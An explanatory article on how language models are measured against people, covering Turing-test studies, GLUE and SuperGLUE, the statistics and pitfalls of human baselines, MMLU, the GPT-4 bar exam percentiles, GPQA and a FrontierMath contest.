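# Measuring language models against people: methods, results and limits

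## What does it mean to measure a language model against people?

A language model is a computer program that produces text. It learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, and further training on feedback adapts it to answer questions, write software and hold conversations. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People often describe how capable a model is by comparing it with humans, saying for example that it beats most students in an exam or that it cannot yet do the work of a junior accountant.

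Most of these comparisons are meant to answer practical questions. Employers and labour ministries want to know which tasks a model could take over from people, and a ranking of models against one another does not show that. People who assess danger want to know whether a model lets a novice do what an expert can. Comparisons with people are also easy to understand, since nearly everyone has a sense of what a schoolchild or a nurse can do. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same reasons for continuing to measure models against people, although most of the paper is about how badly researchers do it.

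### Benchmarks and scores

Researchers usually test a model by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Each question or task is called an item, and in the simplest case the score is the share of items the model gets right. Some items take more than one reply. To repair a program, for example, a model has to read files, change them, run the program and check the result, perhaps a hundred times. A model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps is called an agent, and the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions is called a scaffold (or harness). An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold.

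A model's score of 80% is poor if the test consists of sums that most nine-year-olds get right, and remarkable if specialists get only half the questions right. If a fifth of the official answers are wrong, 80% may be the highest score a model can get by answering correctly. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* gives the real example of OpenAI's o1 model, which scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a technical benchmark. It concludes that nobody really knows whether that score makes o1 ready for use throughout the economy, or which human abilities o1 could replicate.

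### Four ways to make the comparison

In an invented example, a small online shop's payment program has a fault that charges customers twice if they press the pay button twice. The task is to find and repair the fault.

The most direct method is to give people and the model the same test. Suppose a researcher collects fifty faults of this sort, writes a hidden check for each that passes only if the repair works, and recruits twenty programmers to attempt them all. If the programmers repair 60% of the faults and the model repairs 80%, the model has outscored those programmers. Their 60% is the human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the model. The twenty programmers are the baseliners. They represent a larger reference population, such as everyone who programs for a living, though in practice baseliners often represent it poorly.

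Another design measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. The researcher records how long programmers take to fix each fault, for example five minutes for a misspelt label, forty minutes for the double payment, and two days for a fault that appears only when the shop is busy. Sorting the model's successes and failures by those times shows where it starts to fail. The researcher can then predict the task length at which the model will succeed half the time, such as three hours. Evaluators call this length the model's time horizon.

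A hidden check can miss many faults in a repair. The model might stop the second payment in a way that also disables refunds, or write code that nobody can follow a year later. Blind judging of finished work addresses this. A professional and the model each submit a repair, the researcher removes the names, and experienced engineers choose which one they would rather accept. The result is a preference rate. For example, the engineers might choose the model's repair in 45 out of 100 pairs.

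The remaining design rates each item by how many people can do it at all. Romero and colleagues write the level of an item as L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would succeed and B is the base of the scale. Each step up the scale divides the number of people who can do the item by B. If one person in 500 could repair the payment fault and B is 10, then p is 0.002 and L is about 2.7. A model's results on items of known level place it on the same scale, even on benchmarks that no person has taken. It is hard to find p because nobody has tested a sample of the world's population on this repair, or on most other tasks, so Romero and colleagues have a language model extrapolate from the test results of narrower groups.

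Whether a model comes out ahead can depend on the study design. The model that repaired 80% of the faults may still lose most of the blind comparisons because its code is ugly. It may also have a time horizon of only an hour, if most of the fifty faults were quick to repair.

### Which people?

"Human level" has no meaning until someone specifies which humans. Nearly everyone in a random sample of adults would fail to repair the payment fault, so a model that repairs such faults one time in ten already outperforms that group. The engineer who wrote the program would repair close to 100% of them. The comparison also depends on how much time the people tested have, whether they may search the web, how much practice they get, and which statistic is used. Twenty programmers may average 60% while the best of them reaches 95%, and the group may reach 100% if a fault counts as repaired whenever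 any one of them repairs it.

Fields have chosen different people to compare machines with, though not always deliberately. IBM tested Deep Blue against the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and Watson against the *Jeopardy!* champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) contrasts these matches with language research, where the level to beat has often been a vague "human baseline".

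### The imitation game

The best-known comparison of machines with people predates any benchmark. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator sends written questions to a man and a woman who are out of sight, and has to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He separately predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this forecast is the source of the figure in a different pass mark that people often quote, a machine that fools 30% of judges in five minutes.

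Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. In each round, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Across 1,023 games, interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, which is close to chance. They chose ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, which shows that they were not simply guessing. In a replication with fifteen-minute conversations, interrogators chose the newer GPT-5 in 59% of games.

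The two leading models had instructions to play a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Without that persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell to 36% and LLaMa's to 38%. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get the best performance out of a test-taker, and here it made the difference between passing and failing. The human witnesses had no such coaching, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had been told to play the same persona. The choice of judges also mattered. LLaMa won 65% of its games when online participants judged and 45% when students did, who could quiz each other about campus life. Turing's paper gives no rule for choosing the judges, so both figures are legitimate results of his test.

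A Finnish version supports the same conclusion, with much less evidence. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges in 36 games identified the model correctly 47% of the time and wrongly 44% of the time, and were undecided in the rest. The researchers had expected Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. But 36 games are too few to rule out that judges have modest skill at telling the model from a person.

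Only 12% of the games in the five-minute studies included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while far more involved small talk, opinions and feelings. A witness's not knowing something was one of the more reliable grounds for a verdict. Similarly, the witness in Turing's own sample dialogue takes thirty seconds over an addition and gets it wrong by a hundred. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, specifically how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, which would explain how a machine can beat real people at it. The results are therefore directly relevant to deception and fraud, but they have little bearing on who could repair the payment program, because judges would assess the quality of the repair regardless of whether its author seemed human.

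### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Language researchers mostly worked with tests that have right answers. GLUE (2018) combined nine short English tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and averaged the results into a single score. Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured human performance on it in *Human vs. Muppet*. They hired online workers, gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and had five of them label each of up to 500 test items. The workers' majority vote scored 87.1, compared with 80.5 for Google's BERT model and 83.9 for the best system at the time.

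So the "human" in this comparison was a committee of five beginners, and Nangia and Bowman called their estimate conservative, with good reason. In judging whether sentences are grammatical, linguistics PhD students had earlier scored 71.3, while the online workers scored 66.4. The best system scored 65.4, 1 point below the workers and about 6 below the students. On items where all five workers agreed, the human average rose to 93.7, though those items were also easier for BERT.

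Training differed even more. One GLUE task asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. BERT had learned from 364,000 labelled pairs and got 89.3% right, against 80.4% for people who had seen 20. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on only 1,000 pairs, its accuracy fell to 77.8%. Which of the two "understands" such questions better depends on whether we compare finished skill or how quickly each learns the task, and the leaderboard measured only finished skill.

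By early July 2019, a system had scored 88.4 on GLUE, above the human score of 87.1, little more than a year after the benchmark's launch. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded in *SuperGLUE* with eight harder tasks. One involves judging whether words have the same sense in different sentences, such as "board" in "room and board" and in a sentence about boarding up windows. Another involves choosing the likelier cause of an event, such as a shadow on the grass. The designers wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve and current systems could not, so they dropped candidates too hard for untrained people or too easy for machines. This selection partly explains the initial gap between people, who scored 89.8, and the best of the designers' own systems, which scored 71.5. The designers still expected the gap to be hard to close.

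It lasted about nineteen months. On 29 December 2020 Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 89.9, and a week later a combination of several DeBERTa models scored 90.3. The results by task, which *DeBERTa* (2020) lists in full, look less like a victory. The combined system was ahead of people on three tasks and behind on five:

| SuperGLUE task | People | DeBERTa (combined) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions on a passage (BoolQ) | 89.0 | 90.4 |
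| Commitment of a writer to a claim (CB) | 97.4 | 96.7 |
| Cause and effect (COPA) | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Questions that draw on several sentences (MultiRC) | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| Missing names in news stories (ReCoRD) | 91.5 | 94.3 |
| Whether one text follows from another (RTE) | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| Word senses (WiC) | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| What a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 100.0 | 95.9 |

(Where a task has two measures, the table gives their average, as the official score does.)

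DeBERTa's lead comes entirely from MultiRC, where the human score is based on the majority vote of four annotators. Without that task, people lead 93.1 to 92.3. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) also put people ahead, 88.7 to 87.6, by using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results, and including two diagnostic sets that the official average omits. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gave the official scores but rightly cautioned that passing the human average did not mean passing people on every task. DeBERTa's developers went further and wrote that their model was "by no means" at a human level of language understanding.

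By 2023, the human entry had fallen to 23rd place on the GLUE leaderboard and 8th on SuperGLUE's, as Declerck and colleagues record. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between strong models. The usual remedy is a harder benchmark. The old human score is then of little use, as Romero and colleagues note, so researchers have to recruit people and measure them again.

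## How is a human baseline collected, and how sound are the existing ones?

Collecting a human baseline means running a small psychology experiment. Researchers have to choose the people, recruit them, give them the test, check that they did it properly and combine their answers into one score. A mistake at any step can change that score by more than the gap between people and the model.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, drew on measurement theory, the study of how to turn behaviour into meaningful numbers, to write recommendations for designing, running and reporting baselines. They condensed these into a checklist and applied it to 115 published baselines. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure the difference between people and models reliably, although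 claims of "super-human" performance often rely on them. An earlier workshop version, *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (2025), covered 113 baselines.

### Choosing and recruiting people

Which people to test depends on the claim the baseline has to support, and carrying out the later steps well cannot make up for choosing the wrong population. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because its goal is to place AI systems within the whole range of human mental ability. A law firm considering a model for checking contracts would learn little from that sample, because most people in it could not do the work.

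Recruitment then narrows the population to the people researchers can easily reach. Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, turned a detective board game into a benchmark and recruited five computer science undergraduates at University College London as baseliners. Their advertisement mentioned solving detective cases, to attract motivated people. Keen computer science students are probably better at puzzles than most adults, so a model that only ties with them may be well ahead of the general public. Leelawat and Griffin also describe an older detective benchmark, True Detective, whose human score comes from solve rates on a puzzle website. Its makers did not specify how many people had tried the puzzles or what their backgrounds were.

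Many researchers recruit through Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk, websites where people do short tasks for pay, and then screen out workers they do not trust. Screening can change who the baseline represents. For the SuperGLUE tasks they measured themselves, Wang and colleagues trained workers on practice items and admitted to the real test only those who scored at or above the median in training. This removes people who misunderstood the task or were not trying, but also people who tried and found it hard, so the published human scores are closer to those of the better half of the workers. Screening on past reliability distorts the baseline less. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends this kind of screen, such as requiring a minimum number of earlier tasks and a minimum share of acceptable work. It also advises researchers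 not to test members of their own team, who have fixed ideas about how to do the task.

### How many people are enough?

Suppose five people take a test of 500 items and score 80%, 85%, 88%, 91% and 96%. Their average is 88%. The standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores typically lie from the average, is 6 points. A model scores 92% on the same test, so it seems to be 4 points better than people.

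But another five people would have had a different average. The standard error estimates how much the average would vary from one group of five to the next. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, which here is 6/√5, or 2.68 points. To get a 95% margin of error, a statistician multiplies the standard error by a factor that depends on the sample size. The factor is about 2 for large samples but 2.78 for five people, because five scores also give only a rough estimate of the spread. The margin is therefore 2.78 × 2.68, or about 7 points either way, so the human average could plausibly be anything from 81% to 95%. The model's 92% lies inside that range, so these data do not show that the model is better than the average person, although it may well be.

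The model's score is uncertain too, because the 500 items are only a sample of the questions the test could have contained. For a score p on n items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.92 × 0.08/500), or 1.2 points, which gives a margin of about 2.4 points. Writing another 1,500 items would halve this margin but barely affect the uncertainty from having only five people. If the spread stayed at 6 points, the researcher would need twelve people to bring the human margin below 4 points, and about twenty to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 4-point lead, even if the model's score were exact.

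The calculation also assumes that the five people are a random sample of the reference population. If all five are computer science students, the margin covers only the chance variation in which students signed up, not the difference between students and everyone else. Testing a hundred more students would not reduce that difference.

Published error bars sometimes account for variation among test items but not among the people tested. *MuSeToM* (2026), a benchmark about how beliefs change with new evidence, compared three human evaluators with 18 models on about 2,400 items. The researchers resampled the stories 10,000 times, and the gap between people and every model held up. This is good evidence that other stories of the same kind would give the same result, but it is no evidence about other people. The researchers acknowledge that their three evaluators were a small and homogeneous group.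 Some famous claims rest on even fewer people. A 2015 paper announcing better-than-human image classification relied on a single human annotator, as Cowley and colleagues point out, so no standard deviation across people can be calculated.

### Giving people and models the same test

People and models should get the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools, as Burnell and colleagues recommend. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes a case where they did not. Researchers had found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The psychologist Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. This gave people an advantage. Unequal preparation can also favour the model, as on the Quora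 task in GLUE, where the model had far more practice than the people did.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the conditions matter. It used 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks, each reduced to two possible answers. Every participant went through four conditions, which combined two viewing times with two question orders. The image appeared either for 80 milliseconds, about long enough to get the gist, or for as long as the participant liked, and participants read the question either before or after seeing the image.

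| What participants saw | Human accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 80-millisecond glimpse, then the question | 66.9 |
| Question, then 80-millisecond glimpse | 68.7 |
| Image for as long as they liked, then the question | 75.8 |
| Question, then image for as long as they liked | 81.0 |

Of the 20 models in the study, 13 beat people in the first condition and only 6 beat them in the last. The 14-point range overstates the problem in ordinary benchmarks, because nobody would propose an 80-millisecond glimpse as the standard for human vision. But the two unhurried conditions also differ by 5 points because of when people read the question, and that is more than the model's lead in the example of the five people.

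One of the ten benchmarks, V\*, asks about small details in large pictures. Its published human score is 98.95%. Participants in *HumanVQA* scored only 60.6% on a sample of its items in the best condition, and they could have scored 50% by guessing. They saw each picture at a fixed size, at most 6.7 inches wide, and could not zoom in, so many of the details were probably too small to see. A model given the full-resolution picture would look superhuman compared with these participants. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom on such tests, or labelling the human score as limited by the display.

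Testing people and models under identical conditions can be unfair, because people get tired, forget things and bring knowledge from outside the test. Cowley and colleagues allowed for these differences when they compared how well people and an image classifier learn a new category from one example. They used computer-generated nonsense objects that nobody could have seen before, and showed blurred reminders of earlier objects so that people would not lose points through poor memory. Their 134 participants recognised the new category on easy trials 95.8% of the time, against 54.4% for the classifier. The classifier did better on the hard trials with categories it had seen five times, by 79.6% to 71.9%. The reminders suit a study of learning, but a researcher measuring how people perform unaided would have to leave them out, and would probably get a lower human score.

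### Pay, effort and hidden help

People may try less hard when they are paid less. Declerck and colleagues found that the workers who set the human scores for SuperGLUE's tasks earned between $3.60 and $23.75 an hour. The lowest rate was for ReCoRD, where the best systems outscored people. For MultiRC, the task that gave DeBERTa its overall lead, the pay is unknown. Declerck and colleagues suggest that poor pay may explain some of the human errors. This is plausible, but nobody repeated the tasks at a higher wage to check.

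The form of payment matters as well as the amount, since a fixed fee per task rewards people for rushing. Leelawat and Griffin paid their students the London Living Wage for their time, and doubled the payment of whoever scored highest on each case. Cowley and colleagues paid a fixed fee, but first ran a pilot to time the task so they could set the fee at roughly $15 an hour. A pilot also reveals confusing instructions before they lower the real participants' scores.

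Researchers usually catch inattentive participants with attention checks, easy items that anyone who is reading will get right. In a typical case, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 experienced fact-checkers through Prolific and excluded four who failed the checks. The study also let participants use the internet and AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. That is sensible in research on how people and AI work together, but the scores would be misleading as a baseline for people without AI.

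More often, participants use AI secretly, and part of the human baseline then measures another model. Attention checks do not prevent this, because chatbots pass them easily. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 online workers in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected AI use in fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm who had used a chatbot, but the difference between the platforms is too large to dismiss.

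*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 submissions from those workers, and found that ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the submissions. The share completed with any AI help may be higher, since most of the workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers did not have.

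A cheating rate of 1% would do little harm to an average over thousands of people. But baselines are usually much smaller, and a few workers did most of the cheating: 21 of the 408 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. One such person among five baseliners could raise or lower the human average by several points. Workers also risk little by cheating. Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came with instructions that clearly forbade AI. Prolific's own detector checks only open-ended answers, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which are common formats for benchmark items. Leelawat and Griffin held each session over video with an experimenter present, which makes it harder to get help secretly but takes far more staff time.

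The answer key needs checking too. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people a sample of items from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations. On average, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On a task about whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The key labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness.

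When most people reject the official answer, their low score reflects the answer key more than their ability. A model may then outscore them by learning the habits of whoever wrote the labels. *HUME* (2025) offers some support for this. It compared people with 13 models that represent the meaning of texts as lists of numbers. The models scored outside the margin of error for people on 14 of 26 tasks, often where the human annotators disagreed. The problem is most serious for matters of judgement and should be much smaller in arithmetic, where a wrong key is a mistake that somebody can correct.

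### Average person, best person or majority vote

Even with perfect data, a researcher has to choose how to summarise people's scores. With the five scores from the earlier example (80%, 85%, 88%, 91% and 96%), the model can rank ahead of or behind people depending on that choice.

| Human score used | Value | Model at 92% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five | 88% | 4 points ahead |
| Best of the five | 96% | 4 points behind |
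| Majority vote, if their errors are unrelated | almost 99% | almost 7 points behind |
| Share of people the model beats | 4 out of 5 | 80th percentile |

The majority vote does so well because the group gets an item wrong only when at least three of its five members do. Real people tend to get the same hard items wrong, so a real vote would gain less. It would still measure a group, which is not the natural comparison for a single run of a model. Declerck and colleagues note that most of SuperGLUE's human scores come from majority votes, but the score of 80.0 for the word-sense task WiC is an average over individuals. A vote would probably have produced a higher score.

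The best human score depends heavily on who took part, and it tends to rise as more people take the test. *MANBench* (2025), a test of reasoning about images and text, reports a "best human" score of 90.48 from one 21-year-old student with experience in programming competitions and the highest grades in the class. The researchers acknowledge that this is only the best person in their experiment. That student scored 100% on judging whether images were consistent and 75% on general knowledge, so even the best person's results are a poor guide to the limit of human ability on each task.

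Burnell and colleagues prefer to report the percentage of people a system outperforms, partly because the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to state. But percentiles need large samples. Beating four people out of five is compatible with beating anywhere from 28% to more than 99% of the population they came from. Leelawat and Griffin report that models rose during 2025 from the bottom quarter of the human group to about the top 5%. That group had only five students, so the 5% figure depends on an assumption about how scores would be distributed in a larger group. The improvement over time is better supported because it comes from comparing the models with one another on the same cases.

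Whether a model beats the human baseline can depend on whether that baseline is a mean or a median. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters marked recordings of people speaking a second language. The researchers measured how closely each rater's marks followed the consensus, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The mean was 0.621 and the median was 0.733, presumably because some poor raters pulled the mean down. A marking program that scored 0.68 would beat the mean but not the median. The researchers used the mean as their main baseline but also checked their conclusion against the median, which is good practice when the two differ this much.

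The right summary of human performance depends on the decision. A company choosing between a model and one employee needs to know how typical individuals perform, while a hospital that has three doctors review every scan should compare the model with the panel. Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing every person's answers, which would let readers calculate whichever figure they need.

### What published baselines look like

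Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark papers, found that 146 papers had one and 305 did not. Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports that introduced benchmarks for questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one report stated a time limit for people, and only one gave the screen resolution, although both affect how well people see. Kang and colleagues note that these are gaps in the documentation. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the original studies were run carefully.

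In 2023, when specialised systems had overtaken the human scores on several language benchmarks, Declerck and colleagues published the best-known criticism of the baselines. They examined how researchers had produced the human scores for SuperGLUE and for SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. On almost all the SuperGLUE tasks, people had answered only a small part of the test that the systems took in full. On BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions, they had answered 100 items, or 3% of the test. The first version of SQuAD took one worker's answer as the human attempt and marked it against other workers' answers, so a person could lose points for choosing a slightly different phrase. Workers were also advised to answer five questions in two minutes.

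Declerck and colleagues found errors in the answer keys as well. One BoolQ question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The accompanying passage describes shower gel as an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is yes. A person who reads the passage carefully will be marked wrong, while a system trained on thousands of similar items can sometimes find a pattern that leads to such an answer.

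They concluded that nobody had good grounds for calling these systems superhuman, but accepted that a fair test might still have put the systems ahead. Their case is strongest for narrow leads, such as DeBERTa's half a point on SuperGLUE, which any one of these faults could reverse. Larger gaps are harder to explain by such faults. The models of late 2026 are far stronger than the systems they examined, so the paper's lasting value is its account of how human scores go wrong.

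Better reporting would let readers spot many of these faults. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, requires developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers must also describe what resources participants could use and how the human test differed from the model's. They must justify summarising the human scores with anything other than the mean or the statistic they used for the model. Cowley and colleagues would add a measure of how much the human scores varied, such as a standard deviation or a confidence interval.

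### The objection about cost

Good baselines take time and money, and benchmarks go out of date quickly. Ying and colleagues accept that collecting human judgements can slow the development of large benchmarks, and they describe cheaper methods as an open research problem. The cost depends heavily on the people and the task. The 424 fact-checkers recruited through Prolific worked for an average of 53 minutes at £15 an hour, or about £5,700 in total before fees. Many research groups could afford that, but each person answered only about 18 items, and practising doctors or lawyers would cost several times as much per hour. For projects that take a professional several days, even twenty baseliners may be unaffordable.

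A small baseline is still useful if researchers are honest about what it can support. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested twelve models on Indian financial regulations and had one person answer 60 of the same items. The person scored 80% and the best model scored 85%. After correcting for the chance that one of the twelve comparisons would look significant by luck, the researchers could not statistically distinguish any model from the person, including one that scored only 66.7%. They describe the human score as a reference point for the scale and say that a specialist would almost certainly have done better.

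That paper shows that the items are fairly hard for a careful person, which readers could not tell from the 85% figure alone. It does not support a claim that a model is better than financial experts, and the researchers do not make one. If developers cannot test even one person, *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows them to explain why a human comparison was not feasible and to offer another reference point, such as expert judgement. High costs are therefore a good reason to test fewer people and make weaker claims, but they do not excuse leaving out the number of people tested, which is easy to report.

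## What do exam questions show about models and experts?

Exams avoid some of the cost of a human baseline because many people already take them and examining bodies publish the results. A developer can give a model the same exam and see where its score would fall among those results. Where no suitable exam exists, researchers have written new questions and paid specialists to answer them. The resulting human figures vary widely in quality, and some of the most quoted are not the scores of people who took the test.

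### MMLU and its estimated experts

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. Many questions come from practice papers for real exams. Each has four options, so guessing gets about 25% right.

Workers on Mechanical Turk scored 34.5%. If a worker knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 34.5% implies that the workers knew about 13% of the answers. That is unsurprising for people without legal or medical training, and it makes 34.5% a very low standard to compare models against. GPT-3, the leading model of the time, scored 43.9%.

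People usually quote an "expert level" of 89.8%, which Hendrycks and colleagues estimated without testing any experts. For subjects taken from real exams with published results, they used the 95th-percentile score, which was around 87% for medicine. For the other subjects they made an educated guess, and then they combined the estimates.

So 89.8% is an estimate of the score an imaginary team would get with a top student for every subject. No single person would come near it, since a superb medical student is an ordinary test-taker in law. A model that reaches it has broader examinable knowledge than any individual, but may still be weaker than the best people in any one subject. A lead of a point or two over the figure means very little, because part of it is guesswork.

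### GPT-4 and the bar exam

A percentile from a real exam compares a model with the people who took the test, so its meaning depends on who they were, as a dispute over GPT-4 showed. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated version of the bar exam that US law graduates take to qualify as lawyers, with a score in about the top 10% of test-takers. Its score of 298 out of 400 was enough to pass in every state that uses the Uniform Bar Exam. Half the marks on that exam come from multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks.

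In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), Eric Martínez traced GPT-4's 90th-percentile ranking to results from February sittings in Illinois. Most people take the bar exam in July, soon after law school. The February group includes many who failed in July, and its average score is much lower. Martínez kept GPT-4's score and changed the comparison group.

| GPT-4 compared with | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays and writing |
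|---|---|---|
| Everyone sitting in February | about 90th | not given |
| Everyone sitting in July | about 68th | about 48th |
| People sitting for the first time | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The last drop in GPT-4's percentile comes from excluding the people who failed, all of whom scored below GPT-4. If GPT-4 is at the 62nd percentile of people taking the exam for the first time, 38 out of 100 scored higher. All 38 passed, because GPT-4's own score was above the pass mark. If 73 of the 100 passed in total, then 38 of those 73, or 52%, did better than GPT-4, which puts it at the 48th percentile of people who passed.

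Martínez's percentiles for first-time test takers and for people who passed are estimates, because he had to assume how scores were distributed. He reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice result but questioned its essay marks, because the exam's official graders had not marked the essays. If those marks were too generous, the true percentiles are lower in every row.

Most readers probably took the original claim to mean that GPT-4 outscored nine lawyers in ten, and the bottom row is the closest to that comparison. GPT-4 scored about level with newly qualified lawyers overall and well below most of them in writing, which is closer to what lawyers do. But people sit the exam after weeks of intensive revision, and lawyers who qualified ten years ago would probably do worse on it today, so GPT-4 might have ranked higher among practising lawyers than among those who had just passed. Nobody seems to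 have tested this.

### GPQA and its two groups of people

In 2023, Rein and colleagues built GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions meant to be too hard for a capable person to answer by searching the web. People with a PhD, or working towards one, wrote the questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Two other experts in the same field then attempted each question. Three people with similar training in a different field also attempted it. These three could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour on a question on average.

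The experts scored 65% and the outsiders 34%, on questions where random guessing would score 25%. This is a much better design than MMLU's, because people answered the actual test questions and the gap between the groups shows how much specialist training adds. The experts' 65% still reflects both their own mistakes and flaws in the questions. After seeing the official answers, experts conceded that some of their errors were plain mistakes, and excluding those raises their score to 74%. The remaining disagreements include questions that were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer.

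Each expert also answered only questions in their own field, whereas a model answers questions in every field. A chemist who took the whole test would be a non-expert in biology and physics. If the three fields had equal shares of the questions, that chemist would score roughly (65 + 34 + 34)/3, or 44%. GPT-4 scored 39% at the benchmark's launch, far below the experts but perhaps not far below one scientist taking the whole test.

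Developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Rein and colleagues chose questions whose official answers the experts supported, sometimes after conceding a mistake, and which most of the outsiders got wrong. The original experts score 81% on this subset and the outsiders 22%, but neither figure is a fair baseline, because the questions were selected using these same people's answers. Their scores therefore include the good and bad luck they had, which is why the outsiders score worse than guessing. A sound baseline needs people whose answers weren't used to choose the questions. OpenAI recruited such a group, all with PhDs, when it released its o1 model in 2024. They averaged 69.7%, and o1 scored about 77%. Romero and colleagues and many others take their expert average of about 70% from this group.

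### The FrontierMath contest

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes an attempt to measure human performance on much harder questions. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, had commissioned 300 original mathematics problems for its FrontierMath benchmark. They range from upper-undergraduate level to a level that challenges Fields Medal winners. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them at first, according to Scientific American.

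In 2025 about forty people competed against OpenAI's o4-mini, run at its medium effort setting, in a contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They were exceptional undergraduates and specialists with graduate training, in eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems, with internet access but no AI tools. The best three teams won prizes of $400 to $1,000.

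| | Problems solved, out of 23 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest team | 3 | 13% |
| Average team | 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini | 5 | 22% |
| Strongest team | 6 | 26% |
| At least one of the eight teams | 8 | 35% |

The model beat the average team by about half a problem, and Epoch AI sensibly treats the two as roughly equal. The 35% figure overstates what one team can do, because it counts eight human attempts at each problem against the model's one. The 19% figure probably understates human ability, since no team had a specialist in each of the contest's four advanced fields. Epoch AI estimates that a fair human score on these 23 problems is 20–30%.

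The choice of problems helped the human teams, but the time limit hurt them. The organisers picked problems that needed little background or matched the participants' training, to compare reasoning and set aside the model's much wider knowledge. Participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes on each. With a week to work, the teams would probably have solved many more problems.

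Epoch AI then tried to extend the result to all of FrontierMath. Research-level problems made up 70% of the contest but 40% of the benchmark, so Epoch AI weighted the scores by difficulty. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the score for all teams together to 52%. By the same calculation, o4-mini should score about 37% on the full benchmark, but it scored 19%. The easier problems in the contest were probably easier than their counterparts in the full set. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem but still offers 30–50% as the most informative baseline. o4-mini's result suggests that this range may be too high.

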